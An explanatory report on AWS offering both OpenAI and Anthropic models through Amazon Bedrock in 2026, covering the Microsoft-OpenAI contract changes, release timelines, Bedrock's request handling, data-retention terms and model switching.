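# AWS's decision to back both OpenAI and Anthropic models

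## What did AWS say in October 2026?

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, rents computers, storage and software to customers over the internet. Its revenue was $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 39% from a year earlier (Amazon, 2026). AWS also sells access to AI models, many of them built by other companies. Two of those companies, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), compete for the same business customers.

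On 12 October 2026, the trade publication CRN published an interview with Ruba Borno, the executive who runs AWS's dealings with outside sales and service firms. *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* (Haranas, 2026) quoted her as saying that AWS offers over a hundred models and has found that "there isn't one model to rule them all".

### The speaker and the audience

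CRN calls Borno AWS's "worldwide channel chief", which means the person who manages AWS's relations with "the channel", the outside firms that sell, install or adapt its products. AWS has more than 140,000 of these partners, according to CRN figures cited in *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). AWS helps pay for their marketing, and its salespeople pursue customers with them.

CRN writes for firms of this kind. A company that wants to automate its insurance claims, for example, may well ask a partner which model to build on. In CRN's *AWS’ 6 Huge Generative AI Products, Partner Plans* (2023), Borno told partners to learn which model suited each customer because models were not all "one-size-fits-all". If AWS carried only one of the two rivals' models, a partner whose customer had chosen the other's might have to take that customer to a different cloud. So the October interview was partly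 a sales message encouraging partners to bring customers to AWS, whichever model those customers prefer.

Justin Copie, chief executive of the AWS partner Innovative Solutions, told CRN that his firm had built "a whole other business" out of moving customers' AI models to AWS, and that he might not have predicted this a year earlier. He had made a similar case that spring in CRN's *AWS’ OpenAI Partnership Is ‘Massive’* (2026), saying that customers want cost-efficient solutions, not one model "for one model's sake". Because his firm earns money from these migrations, his praise is better evidence of what partners want to hear than of how models compare.

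### Models, inference and tokens

The models are mostly large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which a developer sets by training the model on a very large body of writing. Running the trained model to answer a request is called inference, and it continues for as long as anybody uses the model.

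Amazon Bedrock, the service at the centre of Borno's remarks, sells inference. A customer's program sends Bedrock a request and names the model it wants to use. AWS runs that model and returns the answer, and the customer has no servers to manage, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock FAQs* explain. For example, the delivery company DoorDash uses Anthropic's Claude on Bedrock to answer calls from drivers who need help, according to Observer's *Why Andy Jassy Is Building AWS Faster Than Its Sales Are Growing* (2026). The research firm Forrester has compared AWS to a grocery store for AI models, with Nova, Amazon's own models, as the store brand.

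Developers of the most advanced models charge by the token, which is usually a word or part of one. Amazon's Ergo model, released in December 2026, costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens on Bedrock, according to Valora Analitik's *AWS amplía su alianza con OpenAI y presenta el modelo Ergo* (2026). At those rates, a request with 2,000 tokens of instructions and documents and a 500-token answer costs about a third of a cent. Ten million such requests cost $35,000, and stronger models can cost many times more. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Uber said it had spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months. In the same article, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, described a shift between big, expensive models and cheaper open ones.

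A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A model could be both, since the first term describes ability and the second describes access. But OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their strongest models to themselves, so a cloud company can offer those models only by agreement with the owner. Ergo, by contrast, is open-weight, and a customer can run it without AWS. Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, writes that people in the industry see open models as less secure, while closed ones generally cost more and allow less customisation but work out of the box.

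### What Borno claimed

Borno says that some customers want speed and others want to cut costs, and that their needs also depend on the work, such as writing software or drawing insights from business data. Borno also says that models "can deliver different output based on what the customer needs". The case for using several models depends on both claims. If one model were the fastest, cheapest and best at every kind of work, customers would have no reason to use a second, even though their needs differ.

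Borno gave no figures for either claim in the interview. She cited no test scores and did not say how many Bedrock customers use more than one model, although AWS could presumably count them. "The thing that we have found" is a fair way to introduce a seller's observation about what customers ask for, but proving that no single model is best would require testing the models.

The "over a hundred" figure counts models, and one company can supply many of them. The OpenAI models that CRN listed on Bedrock included GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and the Anthropic ones included Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Developers sell ranges like these largely so that customers can trade ability against speed and price. A customer who needs a fast, cheap model for one job and a stronger one for another may therefore find both in Anthropic's range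 alone. Speed and cost, the examples Borno gave, are better reasons to offer many models than to offer models from many companies.

Some of the strongest language around the interview is CRN's own. CRN writes in its headline that AWS rejects an "AI model monopoly", and opens the article by predicting that no single provider will monopolise the market. Borno never mentions monopoly in the published quotations. She calls Anthropic and OpenAI "key partners" and says AWS believes in model choice. "Open model strategy" is also CRN's phrase, and it means AWS is open to many suppliers, not that it uses open-weight models.

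"Backs" is another word from the headline, and it covers four different activities:

- AWS lists both companies' models on Bedrock, where customers pay to use them.
- Amazon puts the models to work in its own products: AWS plans, for instance, to use OpenAI's security model GPT-6 Cyber in AWS Continuum to deal with vulnerabilities in code, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up*.
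- AWS sells jointly with both companies, or in Borno's words is "co-selling together to customers", with channel partners alongside.
- Amazon invests in both companies, including a planned $50 billion in OpenAI that it announced in 2026.

AWS could do any one of these without the others, and it did not commit in the interview to treating the two companies equally in any of them.

Copie, the partner, supported the same policy for a different reason. Whereas Borno values choice because the models differ, Copie thinks they have mostly become "smart enough", and are now similar enough that customers can choose on business grounds rather than by which is cleverest. Both could be right about different kinds of work, since many models may handle a routine summary equally well while only a few can manage a difficult piece of programming.

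### Jassy's forecast

Borno was stating company policy. On 29 October Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors on the quarterly earnings call that he had learned from more than twenty years in technology "that there is not one tool to rule the world". By Millward's account, Jassy thinks six to eight models could become capable of handling at least 95% of workloads (the jobs that customers run) over the next two to three years, with different models standing out in reasoning, coding, visual tasks, response time and cost. Jassy expects most customers to use several models, and "many will use multiple models in the same generative AI application".

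The 95% figure comes from CRN's paraphrase, and it is ambiguous. It could mean that each of the six to eight models will be able to do nearly everything, or that the models will cover nearly everything between them. In *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese report of the same call, 鲍 (2026) reports that Jassy expects six to eight evenly matched frontier models, which favours the first reading. If so, the forecast is closer to Copie's view than to Borno's. For 95% of jobs, a customer could choose any of the models on price, but could just as easily pick one and stay with it. Most customers will use several, as Jassy predicts, only if the differences in strength he listed are large enough to justify running more than one.

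Jassy's historical example has a similar weakness. He recalled that people first expected Google's TensorFlow to be the dominant AI framework (the software programmers use to build and train models), and that PyTorch is now much bigger. This is a good warning against assuming that an early leader will stay ahead. It gives less support to the idea that many tools will flourish side by side, because in Jassy's account one large winner replaced another.

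On the call, Jassy predicted that Bedrock could become as large as EC2 (Elastic Compute Cloud), the core AWS service that rents out computing power. Start-ups once had to buy servers and rent data-centre space before they could write an application. Furrier (2026) recalls in *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift* that EC2 let developers get the same resources through software. An EC2 customer rents a virtual machine and decides what to run on it, whereas a Bedrock customer requests answers from a model and AWS manages the machines.

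Amazon reported that the number of tokens Bedrock processed rose nearly 17-fold in a year and that spending by Fortune 500 companies rose nearly sevenfold. Bedrock had more than 300,000 active customers in October, according to AWS figures in Valora Analitik. These figures don't show how close Bedrock is to EC2. Jassy called Bedrock the fastest-growing "multibillion-dollar" service in AWS's history, but a few billion dollars would still be a small part of AWS's annualized revenue of $184 billion.

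### The history of the phrase at AWS

AWS executives were using Borno's line more than three years before the interview. In Semafor's *Amazon's vision* (23 June 2023), Matt Wood, then a vice president of product at AWS, said it did not seem that there would be "one model to rule them all". AWS had announced Bedrock only that April, with models from AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Stability AI and Amazon itself, according to ITPro's *AWS Bedrock distances firm from Microsoft, Google in generative AI race*. In June the service was still in limited preview. Wood said that new models were appearing almost every week and that, for some of them, "we don't know what they're good at yet".

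AWS took the position before it had much experience of customers choosing among models on Bedrock. The belief that Borno introduces with "we have found" therefore did not come from the three years of sales since, though those sales may well have confirmed it.

Other executives repeated the point in 2023. Amazon wrote "No one model will rule them all" in its account of a keynote by AWS vice president Swami Sivasubramanian at the company's New York summit. Adam Selipsky, then AWS's chief executive, spoke of "putting a premium on flexibility and choice" in Axios' *Amazon Web Services CEO Adam Selipsky spreads his AI bets* (2023). He thought it was hubris for anyone to claim to know who would win from generative AI.

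Jassy had also made his point before. He said "There is never going to be one tool to rule the world" on 3 December 2024 at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, where he was introducing six Amazon models called Nova, as SiliconANGLE's *Scaling up* (2024) reported. A year later Matt Garman, Selipsky's successor, said in CRN's *AWS Trainium3 AI Is ‘The Best Inference Platform In The World’* (2025) that innovation happens in many places, "not just inside the walls of Amazon", and noted that customers could use Google's Gemini models with AWS's tools for running AI agents.

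The claim that no single model suits everyone has served AWS's interests at every stage. In 2023 AWS had an obvious reason to make it, because it could not sell the best-known model, OpenAI's GPT-4. In 2024 the claim helped to explain why Amazon was adding more models of its own. By late 2026 AWS had become "a broker of AI services", as Jeremy Roberts, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Observer, and a broker benefits from variety. The claim may still be true, but AWS's repetition of it adds little evidence that it is.

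By October 2026, AWS could offer more OpenAI models than it could in 2025. Borno was already calling model choice AWS's strategy "from the beginning" in CRN's *AWS’ ‘Huge’ OpenAI, CrowdStrike Partner Play And AI Edge Over Competitors* (2025), when the only OpenAI models AWS could offer were two open-weight ones, GPT OSS 120B and GPT OSS 20B. Valora Analitik dates the arrival of OpenAI's models on Bedrock under the new partnership to June 2026. For a long time before that, OpenAI's ties to Microsoft had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", as its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo quoted in EMARKETER's *OpenAI leans on AWS Bedrock for the future of business AI adoption*.

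## Why could AWS not sell both companies' leading models before 2026?

Before 2026, AWS could not sell OpenAI's closed models because a contract with OpenAI gave Microsoft the exclusive right to sell them. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, competes with AWS. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and $10 billion more at the start of 2023 (Tanna, 2026, *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*). Anthropic had no such contract keeping its models off AWS.

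Microsoft (2025) set out the terms in January 2025, when its contract with OpenAI had almost six years left. The OpenAI API was "exclusive to Azure". An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's program send requests to a model and get answers back. Customers could buy access from OpenAI or Microsoft, but the models ran on Azure either way. Each company also paid the other a share of revenue.

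AWS could not sell OpenAI's models itself, but its customers could still use them by sending requests straight to OpenAI. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, told the business newsletter Stratechery in April 2026 that many start-ups did this while keeping the rest of their computing on AWS. Customers who did so had to manage a second supplier, with its own bill and security arrangements, and send data outside AWS. A start-up might hardly notice this, but for a bank that has to vet every company handling its data, it could be reason enough to pick a different model.

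### Bedrock without OpenAI's leading models

Claude has been part of Bedrock since AWS announced the service on 13 April 2023, when SiliconANGLE (2023) listed it among the first models. Quartz noted that former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic and that Google was backing it, so AWS was already willing to offer a model that a competitor had helped fund. Andy Jassy told CNBC that day that companies wanted to start with a model that was "big and great already" and adapt it for their own purposes.

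By November 2023 Cohere and Meta had joined the list, and Amazon (2023) was promoting Bedrock updates that "expand model choice". OpenAI was missing until August 2025, when AWS added OpenAI's two open-weight models to Bedrock and to SageMaker, another AWS service for building and running models. *AWS doubles up on enterprise AI with Anthropic, OpenAI deals* (Blackman, 2025) reported this addition and the arrival of Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's leading closed models.

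AWS could offer OpenAI's open-weight models because it could run them without using the API that Microsoft controlled. These were of little use to customers who wanted OpenAI's best models, which remained closed. So for more than two years AWS sold Anthropic's leading models and none of OpenAI's.

By the end of 2025 OpenAI was also renting computing power from AWS, but renting machines to OpenAI does not by itself give a cloud company the right to sell OpenAI's models to others.

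### A deal built around the contract

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement in October 2025. The new terms, which OpenAI (2025) published on 28 October, kept OpenAI's API exclusive to Azure until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of work. An independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

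The new terms also let OpenAI develop products jointly with other companies. Any resulting "API product" had to stay on Azure, but OpenAI could offer other joint products on any cloud. OpenAI and Microsoft did not define this distinction in the public summary, and Amazon's next deal depended on the distinction.

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with Amazon, of which Amazon's planned investment was one part. There were two products for AWS to sell:

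- OpenAI and AWS would build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" on Bedrock, in which AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps) could keep their memory and context from one step to the next.
- AWS would become the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of agents.

The word "stateful" mattered because of the contract. An ordinary API request is stateless, meaning the model keeps nothing after it answers, so the customer's program has to resend the earlier conversation with each new request. A stateful service stores that history and supplies it to the model. OpenAI and Amazon could therefore argue that they were selling more than access to an API.

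Microsoft and OpenAI limited this opening in a joint statement the same day. Azure remained the exclusive cloud for stateless APIs, and any stateless requests from OpenAI's work with another company, "including Amazon", would run on Azure. Frontier would also stay on Azure. Read together, the two announcements allowed AWS to sell agents that used OpenAI's models, but not the models by themselves, which is how Bedrock customers were used to buying models.

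The distinction was hard to maintain, because a language model underneath a stateful service still takes in text and returns text, and the difference lay mostly in the software around it. Jackson (2026) wrote in *Could Microsoft sue OpenAI over $50bn AI deal with Amazon?* that Amazon and OpenAI had said they were building a system that worked around the contract. In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against both companies. According to Tanna's summary of that report for Reuters, Microsoft executives thought the approach was unworkable and would break the spirit of the contract, if not the letter. "We will sue them if they breach it", a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper.

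The companies were already in talks to settle the matter, and Microsoft never sued. But the dispute was a risk for customers as well as for Amazon. If a court had sided with Microsoft, OpenAI might have had to withdraw the new service or move part of it to Azure after customers had built their agents on it.

### The amendment of 27 April 2026

On Friday 24 April Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, interviewed Garman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the new agent service. Thompson said the service was not just a way to sell OpenAI's models on AWS, adding "I don't think that's allowed". Altman accepted the description. On Sunday Thompson heard that Microsoft would announce something the next morning, and wondered whether it might be a lawsuit.

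Instead, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had amended their agreement. These are the main terms:

- OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud. This is the term that AWS needed, and it made the argument over stateless and stateful products irrelevant.
- Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and new products ship first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Taken literally, both conditions must hold, which makes little sense. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, reads the phrase as meaning that either is enough. The companies did not say how long Azure's head start must be.
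- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The end date is the one from October 2025.
- Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of revenue. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes this as the price of ending exclusivity: Microsoft had been paying a share on the OpenAI products it resold through its cloud.
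- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, at the same percentage as before but up to a total cap. These payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress, whereas under the October terms they would have ended once the panel confirmed AGI.

Microsoft may well profit when AWS sells OpenAI's models. In February, Microsoft said that its share of OpenAI's revenue "has always included" money from OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds. If that is still true, Microsoft receives some of what OpenAI earns through Bedrock until the cap is reached or 2030 ends. Microsoft is also a large shareholder, with about 27% of OpenAI as of October 2025.

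Thompson thinks Microsoft agreed because of its shareholding in OpenAI. Many large companies cared most about getting models on the cloud they already used, which Anthropic could offer and OpenAI could not. On this view, the exclusive right helped Azure but hurt Microsoft by damaging its investment in OpenAI. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* reported that Microsoft's shares fell about 3% that day, so investors seem, at least at first, to have focused more on the harm to Azure than on the benefit to the stake.

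Foley writes that the amendment seemed to give Microsoft's official blessing to what was already happening, since OpenAI had deals with AWS and Google Cloud. That is fair for the February partnership, whose legal basis was in dispute, but it understates the change for Bedrock. AWS had no agreed right to sell OpenAI's closed models through an ordinary API until 27 April.

### OpenAI's models reach Bedrock

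The next day, 28 April, Amazon (2026) announced three AWS services in limited preview, available only to selected customers: OpenAI's latest models on Bedrock, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Bedrock Managed Agents, which packages OpenAI's models with memory, identity and permissions for each agent. The newsletter The Deep View wrote that adding OpenAI's models filled Bedrock's "biggest gap".

The launch included the models themselves as well as the agents. Liguori, an AWS executive quoted in *Amazon’s OpenAI gambit signals a new phase in the cloud wars*, said it offered the stateless APIs that most developers already used, so customers could move existing programs to AWS without writing new software. Four days earlier, Thompson had thought such a sale impossible. AWS had presumably been preparing while Microsoft and OpenAI negotiated, since it could hardly have built all this so quickly.

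On 1 June, five weeks after the amendment, AWS made GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex generally available, meaning any customer could use them for real work, according to its *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026). The GPT-5.6 family came on 9 July, in three versions: Sol for difficult reasoning, Terra for everyday work and Luna for fast, cheap tasks. On 11 August AWS began offering two OpenAI cybersecurity services to eligible customers. GPT-6 Astra, which AWS called OpenAI's most capable model to date, arrived on 8 September.

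AWS kept adding Anthropic's models over the same period. It featured Claude Haiku 5.5 in its weekly round-up of 13 October, the day after CRN published its interview with Borno. By then AWS offered current, closed models from both companies on one service, which it could not have done a year earlier.

On 1 December OpenAI (2026) said that its models had grown faster on Bedrock than those of any other provider, but it gave no totals. Fast growth is easier from a small base, and Anthropic had started three years earlier, so we can't tell from this which company's models Bedrock customers use more.

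OpenAI also said that Managed Agents, which seems to have grown out of February's Stateful Runtime Environment, was in public preview. A public preview is open to more customers than a limited preview but comes before general availability. So the service that Amazon and OpenAI had designed to fit within Microsoft's contract was still unfinished in December, while the models themselves, which the contract had kept off AWS, had been generally available for six months.

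### Has "Azure first" delayed AWS?

Microsoft's right to get new products first could in theory have left AWS permanently behind, but so far the delays have been short. The table compares the dates of the main releases since April.

| Model | Azure | Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Announced in April 2026 | Generally available 1 June |
| GPT-5.6 family | Available 9 July | Generally available 9 July |
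| GPT-6 Astra | Limited access from 3 September; generally available by 14 September | Generally available 8 September |

GPT-5.5 had the longest gap, but it is weak evidence of the new rule's effect. Microsoft announced the model for Foundry, Azure's counterpart to Bedrock, while the old exclusivity was still in force. AWS then took some weeks to move its own version from preview to general release.

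GPT-5.6 is a better test because OpenAI released it well after the amendment. Microsoft (2026) announced it for Foundry the same day AWS did. Azure may have been hours ahead, which would satisfy the wording.

Azure offered GPT-6 Astra five days before AWS, but only to some customers. Microsoft's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), first published on 3 September, announced access through a limited programme that would widen over the following days. Microsoft later revised the post to say that all customers could use the model, and last changed it on 14 September. The general release on Azure could have come at any time between those dates, so some Azure customers outside the limited programme may have been able to get Astra on AWS before they could get it from Microsoft.

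OpenAI does not seem to have been holding AWS back either. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promised the model through OpenAI's own API, Azure and Bedrock "in the coming days" (translated from the Latvian version). Two clean cases are not many, and OpenAI and Microsoft could apply the rule more strictly in future. But a delay of five days at most is unlikely to make a company switch cloud providers.

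### Did AWS choose this policy or need it?

AWS may have wanted to sell every leading model since 2023 but been unable to until the amendment. Its conduct fits this reading well. It opened Bedrock with other companies' models even though it had its own Titan models to promote, and it added OpenAI's open-weight models while they were still new. Thompson asked Garman whether AWS had ended up neutral on purpose or by luck. Garman replied, "A little bit on purpose", and said AWS had taken the same approach with databases.

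The less flattering reading is that AWS praised choice because it had no leading model of its own and could not get OpenAI's, so a wide selection was about the best thing it had to sell. AWSInsider's *AWS Debuts 'Bedrock' Generative AI Tool* (2023) described AWS as the last of the three big clouds to join the generative AI race, after Microsoft had put a GPT model into Bing and Google had answered with Bard.

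The speed of the April launch doesn't show whether AWS believed in offering customers a choice of models. Garman agreed that customers had been asking for OpenAI's models, and almost any cloud company would have started selling them as soon as it could.

AWS has accepted exclusivity when it benefits. For example, it agreed to be the sole outside distributor for Frontier. Altman also told Thompson that OpenAI was offering Managed Agents "exclusively with Amazon". When Thompson asked whether AWS would build the same service for other companies' models, Garman said only that AWS was focused on OpenAI for now. AWS has also favoured its own models in its marketing. At its December 2025 conference, it promoted Nova and gave much less attention to Anthropic and the OpenAI computing deal, according to Forrester's *What We Saw At AWS re:Invent 2025*.

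AWS seems committed to offering a wide choice of models on AWS, which is narrower than believing that customers should be able to get any product anywhere. That commitment dates back to 2023 and probably began at least partly as a way to compete without OpenAI's models. This origin is compatible with a lasting commitment, since a company can adopt a policy out of necessity and keep it because it helps sales.

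Microsoft's example suggests that AWS might have backed both companies anyway. Microsoft had the exclusive right that AWS lacked, and by April 2026 it too was working with Anthropic. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, saw this as part of a general shift towards using several models and suppliers.

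## How does Bedrock put rival models behind one service?

AWS runs both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on machines it controls, with one system of permissions, logs and billing. A company's security and finance staff can therefore handle the two suppliers in much the same way. Its programmers have to account for more differences, because the models accept different request formats, have different extra features and respond differently to the same instructions.

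### The path of one request

Suppose a phone company has built an assistant on Bedrock, and a customer types "Why did my bill go up this month?" The company's program adds its own instructions and any earlier messages, then sends everything to an endpoint, a web address where AWS accepts requests. Bedrock has two endpoints, `bedrock-runtime` and `bedrock-mantle`. AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* recommends `bedrock-runtime` for most new applications.

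AWS first checks who sent the request. The program either signs the request with AWS credentials or attaches a Bedrock API key (a secret string that works like a password). The identity behind the credentials or key also needs permission to run the requested model. The company sets these permissions in AWS's IAM (Identity and Access Management) system, which also controls who can open its databases. For example, the company could let the billing assistant use one model and reserve a more expensive one for its engineers.

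The request names a model with a short identifier, such as `openai.gpt-6-astra` or `anthropic.claude-sonnet-5`. The prefix `us.` keeps processing in AWS's US data centres, while `global.` lets AWS send the request anywhere in the world. The choice can affect the price. For shorter requests to GPT-6 Astra, AWS charges $11 per million input tokens with `us.` and $10 with `global.`.

The program also has to write its request in a format that the model accepts. `bedrock-runtime` offers five:

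- InvokeModel, which passes along a request written in the supplier's own format.
- Converse, AWS's common format for models from different suppliers.
- Chat Completions and Responses, which are OpenAI's formats.
- Messages, which is Anthropic's.

No format works with everything. GPT-6 Astra accepts Converse, Chat Completions and Responses, but not Messages or InvokeModel.

If the company has set up Guardrails, AWS's configurable safety filters, AWS can check the customer's question before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the customer. The model runs on specialised chips, either Nvidia's or Amazon's own Trainium. In the first stage, called prefill, the chips process the whole prompt and build a working memory of it. In the second, called decode, they produce the answer one token at a time. Haranas reports that a new AWS system, Trainium3SR, uses a different type of chip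 for each stage to speed up decode. Decode is slow because each token depends on the ones before it, which is probably one reason Astra's output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens.

AWS records the call in CloudTrail, its log of activity in a customer's account, and counts requests, tokens and errors in CloudWatch. Since June 2026, CloudWatch has also covered `bedrock-mantle`, with separate figures for each model and project, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds Amazon CloudWatch metrics for OpenAI- and Anthropic-compatible APIs* (2026). The phone company could use these figures to see how much of its spending comes from the billing assistant.

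The charge then goes on the company's AWS bill, but not always under Bedrock. AWS sells Claude Sonnet 5 through AWS Marketplace, its shop for other companies' products, so the cost appears under the supplier's name, as AWS's *Claude Sonnet 5* explains. Anyone who checks only the Bedrock line will underestimate the company's AI spending.

### Project Mantle

In early 2025, Bedrock customers were repeatedly getting error messages and sometimes waiting weeks for computing capacity, according to The Information's *How Six AWS Engineers Rebuilt Bedrock to Challenge Microsoft*. The engineers built a new inference engine, the software that receives requests, assigns them to machines holding the right model and returns the answers. AWS called the engine Project Mantle and was describing it publicly by December 2025.

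According to AWS's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2025), Mantle makes it quicker to add new models and manages computing capacity in shared pools, which lets AWS give customers higher limits from the start. These are AWS's claims about its own product, but pooling is at least a sensible response to the shortages The Information reported.

AWS still rations capacity in two ways. On `bedrock-runtime`, each account has a fixed limit on requests and tokens per minute. On `bedrock-mantle`, AWS allows more at first and may briefly queue a request when the machines are busy. The fixed limits can be tighter than they seem. For GPT-6 Astra, AWS counts each output token as ten, so a 400-token answer uses 4,000 tokens of the allowance.

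Mantle also made Bedrock compatible with programs written for OpenAI. AWS added OpenAI's Responses format on 4 December 2025, and developers could move a program over by changing the web address it called, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Responses API from OpenAI* (2025). AWS therefore already had an interface that OpenAI's customers knew how to use when Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights in April 2026. This helps to explain how AWS could announce OpenAI's closed models the next day.

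Mantle is an engine and `bedrock-mantle` is one of two endpoints that lead to it, which causes some confusion. By August 2026 both endpoints ran on the new engine. They have also become more alike as AWS has added missing features, so complaints about what Bedrock lacks go out of date quickly. In July, AWS's *Endpoint availability by models* did not list the Responses format for `bedrock-runtime`, but by August AWS offered it there. In August, `bedrock-mantle` rejected requests that required Claude to answer in a fixed data format, according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, but by November it accepted them.

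### Shared controls

When OpenAI's closed models arrived in April 2026, Amazon said they came with the controls that Bedrock customers already used. Besides IAM permissions and CloudTrail logs, these include:

- Private networking. A service called PrivateLink connects a customer's private network to Bedrock without sending traffic over the public internet.
- Encryption, both while data travels and while AWS stores it.
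- Spending commitments. Large customers often promise to spend a minimum amount with AWS in return for discounts, and their use of OpenAI's models counts towards it.

This could save the phone company more work than the common request format does, because the company's lawyers and security staff have already approved AWS.

Guardrails work on the `bedrock-runtime` endpoint but not on `bedrock-mantle`, where AWS puts some of its newer features, such as built-in web search. Their coverage is therefore narrower than Amazon's list of inherited controls suggests. A program can use both endpoints, but it can't use Guardrails and built-in web search in the same request.

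### What the suppliers can see

OpenAI and Anthropic don't see what customers send to their models on Bedrock. Each supplier delivers its model to AWS, which copies the software into a "Model Deployment Account" that AWS owns and operates. AWS has one such account per supplier in each AWS Region (a geographic group of data centres). Suppliers can't enter these accounts, so they can't access the logs, prompts or answers, according to AWS's *Data protection*.

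AWS also aims to prevent its own employees from reading a prompt while the model is processing it. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* explains that engineers left out the usual tools for logging in to a machine remotely, and that any new inference software needs a verified signature before it can run.

This protection has exceptions, because AWS keeps some prompts and answers to look for misuse. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and AWS's *Data retention* set out different terms for different models:

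| Models | What AWS keeps for abuse checks | Can AWS staff read it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed models | Traffic that an automated classifier flags, for up to 30 days | The checks are automated |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All traffic, for up to 30 days | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | No |

A customer has to opt in to human review before using the Fable models. If its account forbids data retention, AWS blocks the request. Some large customers can get an exemption, but the current exemption for Fable 5 and 5.1 lasts only until 31 December 2026.

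When Fable 5 launched in June, customers had to agree to let Anthropic receive their prompts and answers, keep them for 30 days and have people review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS now does the reviewing itself and says it does not share content with suppliers "today". A bank that approved Bedrock in May because suppliers never saw its data would have had to reconsider for Fable in June, and again after the change. It is safest to check the terms for each model rather than for Bedrock as a whole.

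Most of the evidence that these protections work comes from AWS. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout says that when one company supplies the infrastructure, the software for running agents and the security controls, customers still need ways to test those controls independently.

### Features tied to one supplier

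Some of Bedrock's features work with only one company's models. On 4 August 2026, AWS released a built-in web search that a program can turn on with a single setting. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches Web Search for OpenAI GPT models* (2026), it worked with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 family. To give Claude web search on Bedrock, a company would have to connect a search service itself.

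Managed agents were also specific to OpenAI at first. Bedrock Managed Agents uses OpenAI's "harness", the software around a model that lets it plan, call tools and keep working through a long task. On 2 December AWS introduced a preview of Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, which uses Anthropic's harness, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). Customers can now get managed agents from either supplier, but the two products use different harnesses, so moving an agent between them is likely to take much more work than changing a model's name. AWS also sells AgentCore, a set of tools for running agents built on any model, which should make switching easier but requires customers to assemble more themselves.

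The same announcement brought Claude to AWS AI Factories, AWS-run machines inside a customer's data centre. This suits organisations that can't let certain data leave their buildings. The Brazilian oil company Petrobras is among those looking to use Claude this way.

Suppliers can also offer more features on their own platforms than AWS does on Bedrock. OpenAI's *Responses API support on Amazon Bedrock* lists web search, file search, image generation and a tool for running code among the features that may be missing, limited or different there. AWS has since added its own version of web search.

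Anthropic has dealt with this gap by selling a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS. Customers sign in with AWS credentials and pay through AWS Marketplace, but Anthropic operates the service and processes the data under its own terms. They usually get new features on the day Anthropic releases them, while Bedrock customers wait for AWS to add them. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* advises organisations to use Bedrock if they need AWS to be the only company processing their data. Customers who care about privacy therefore need to know which of the two services they are using.

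Some models are open only to certain customers. OpenAI's security model GPT-6 Cyber is available on Bedrock only to eligible customers, through a programme called Daybreak Red. Anthropic similarly requires customers to go through a verification programme for Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying system with Fable 5.2, a model AWS added to Bedrock on 9 November, but has different capabilities and access terms. Being an AWS customer in good standing isn't enough to get access, because a model that can find security holes for defenders can also do so for attackers.

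### Replacing Claude with GPT in a customer service assistant

Suppose the phone company's assistant runs on Claude Sonnet 5, and the company wants to know whether GPT-6 Astra would handle disputed bills better. If its programmers used the Converse format, they can switch models by replacing the first of these lines with the second:

```
modelId="global.anthropic.claude-sonnet-5"
modelId="global.openai.gpt-6-astra"
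```

The day after Astra's release, Classmethod's *I Tried Out OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, Now Generally Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) described calling the model through Bedrock's Converse API. An administrator may need to give a program permission to use the new model. Programmers who used Anthropic's Messages format also have to rewrite their requests, because Astra doesn't accept that format.

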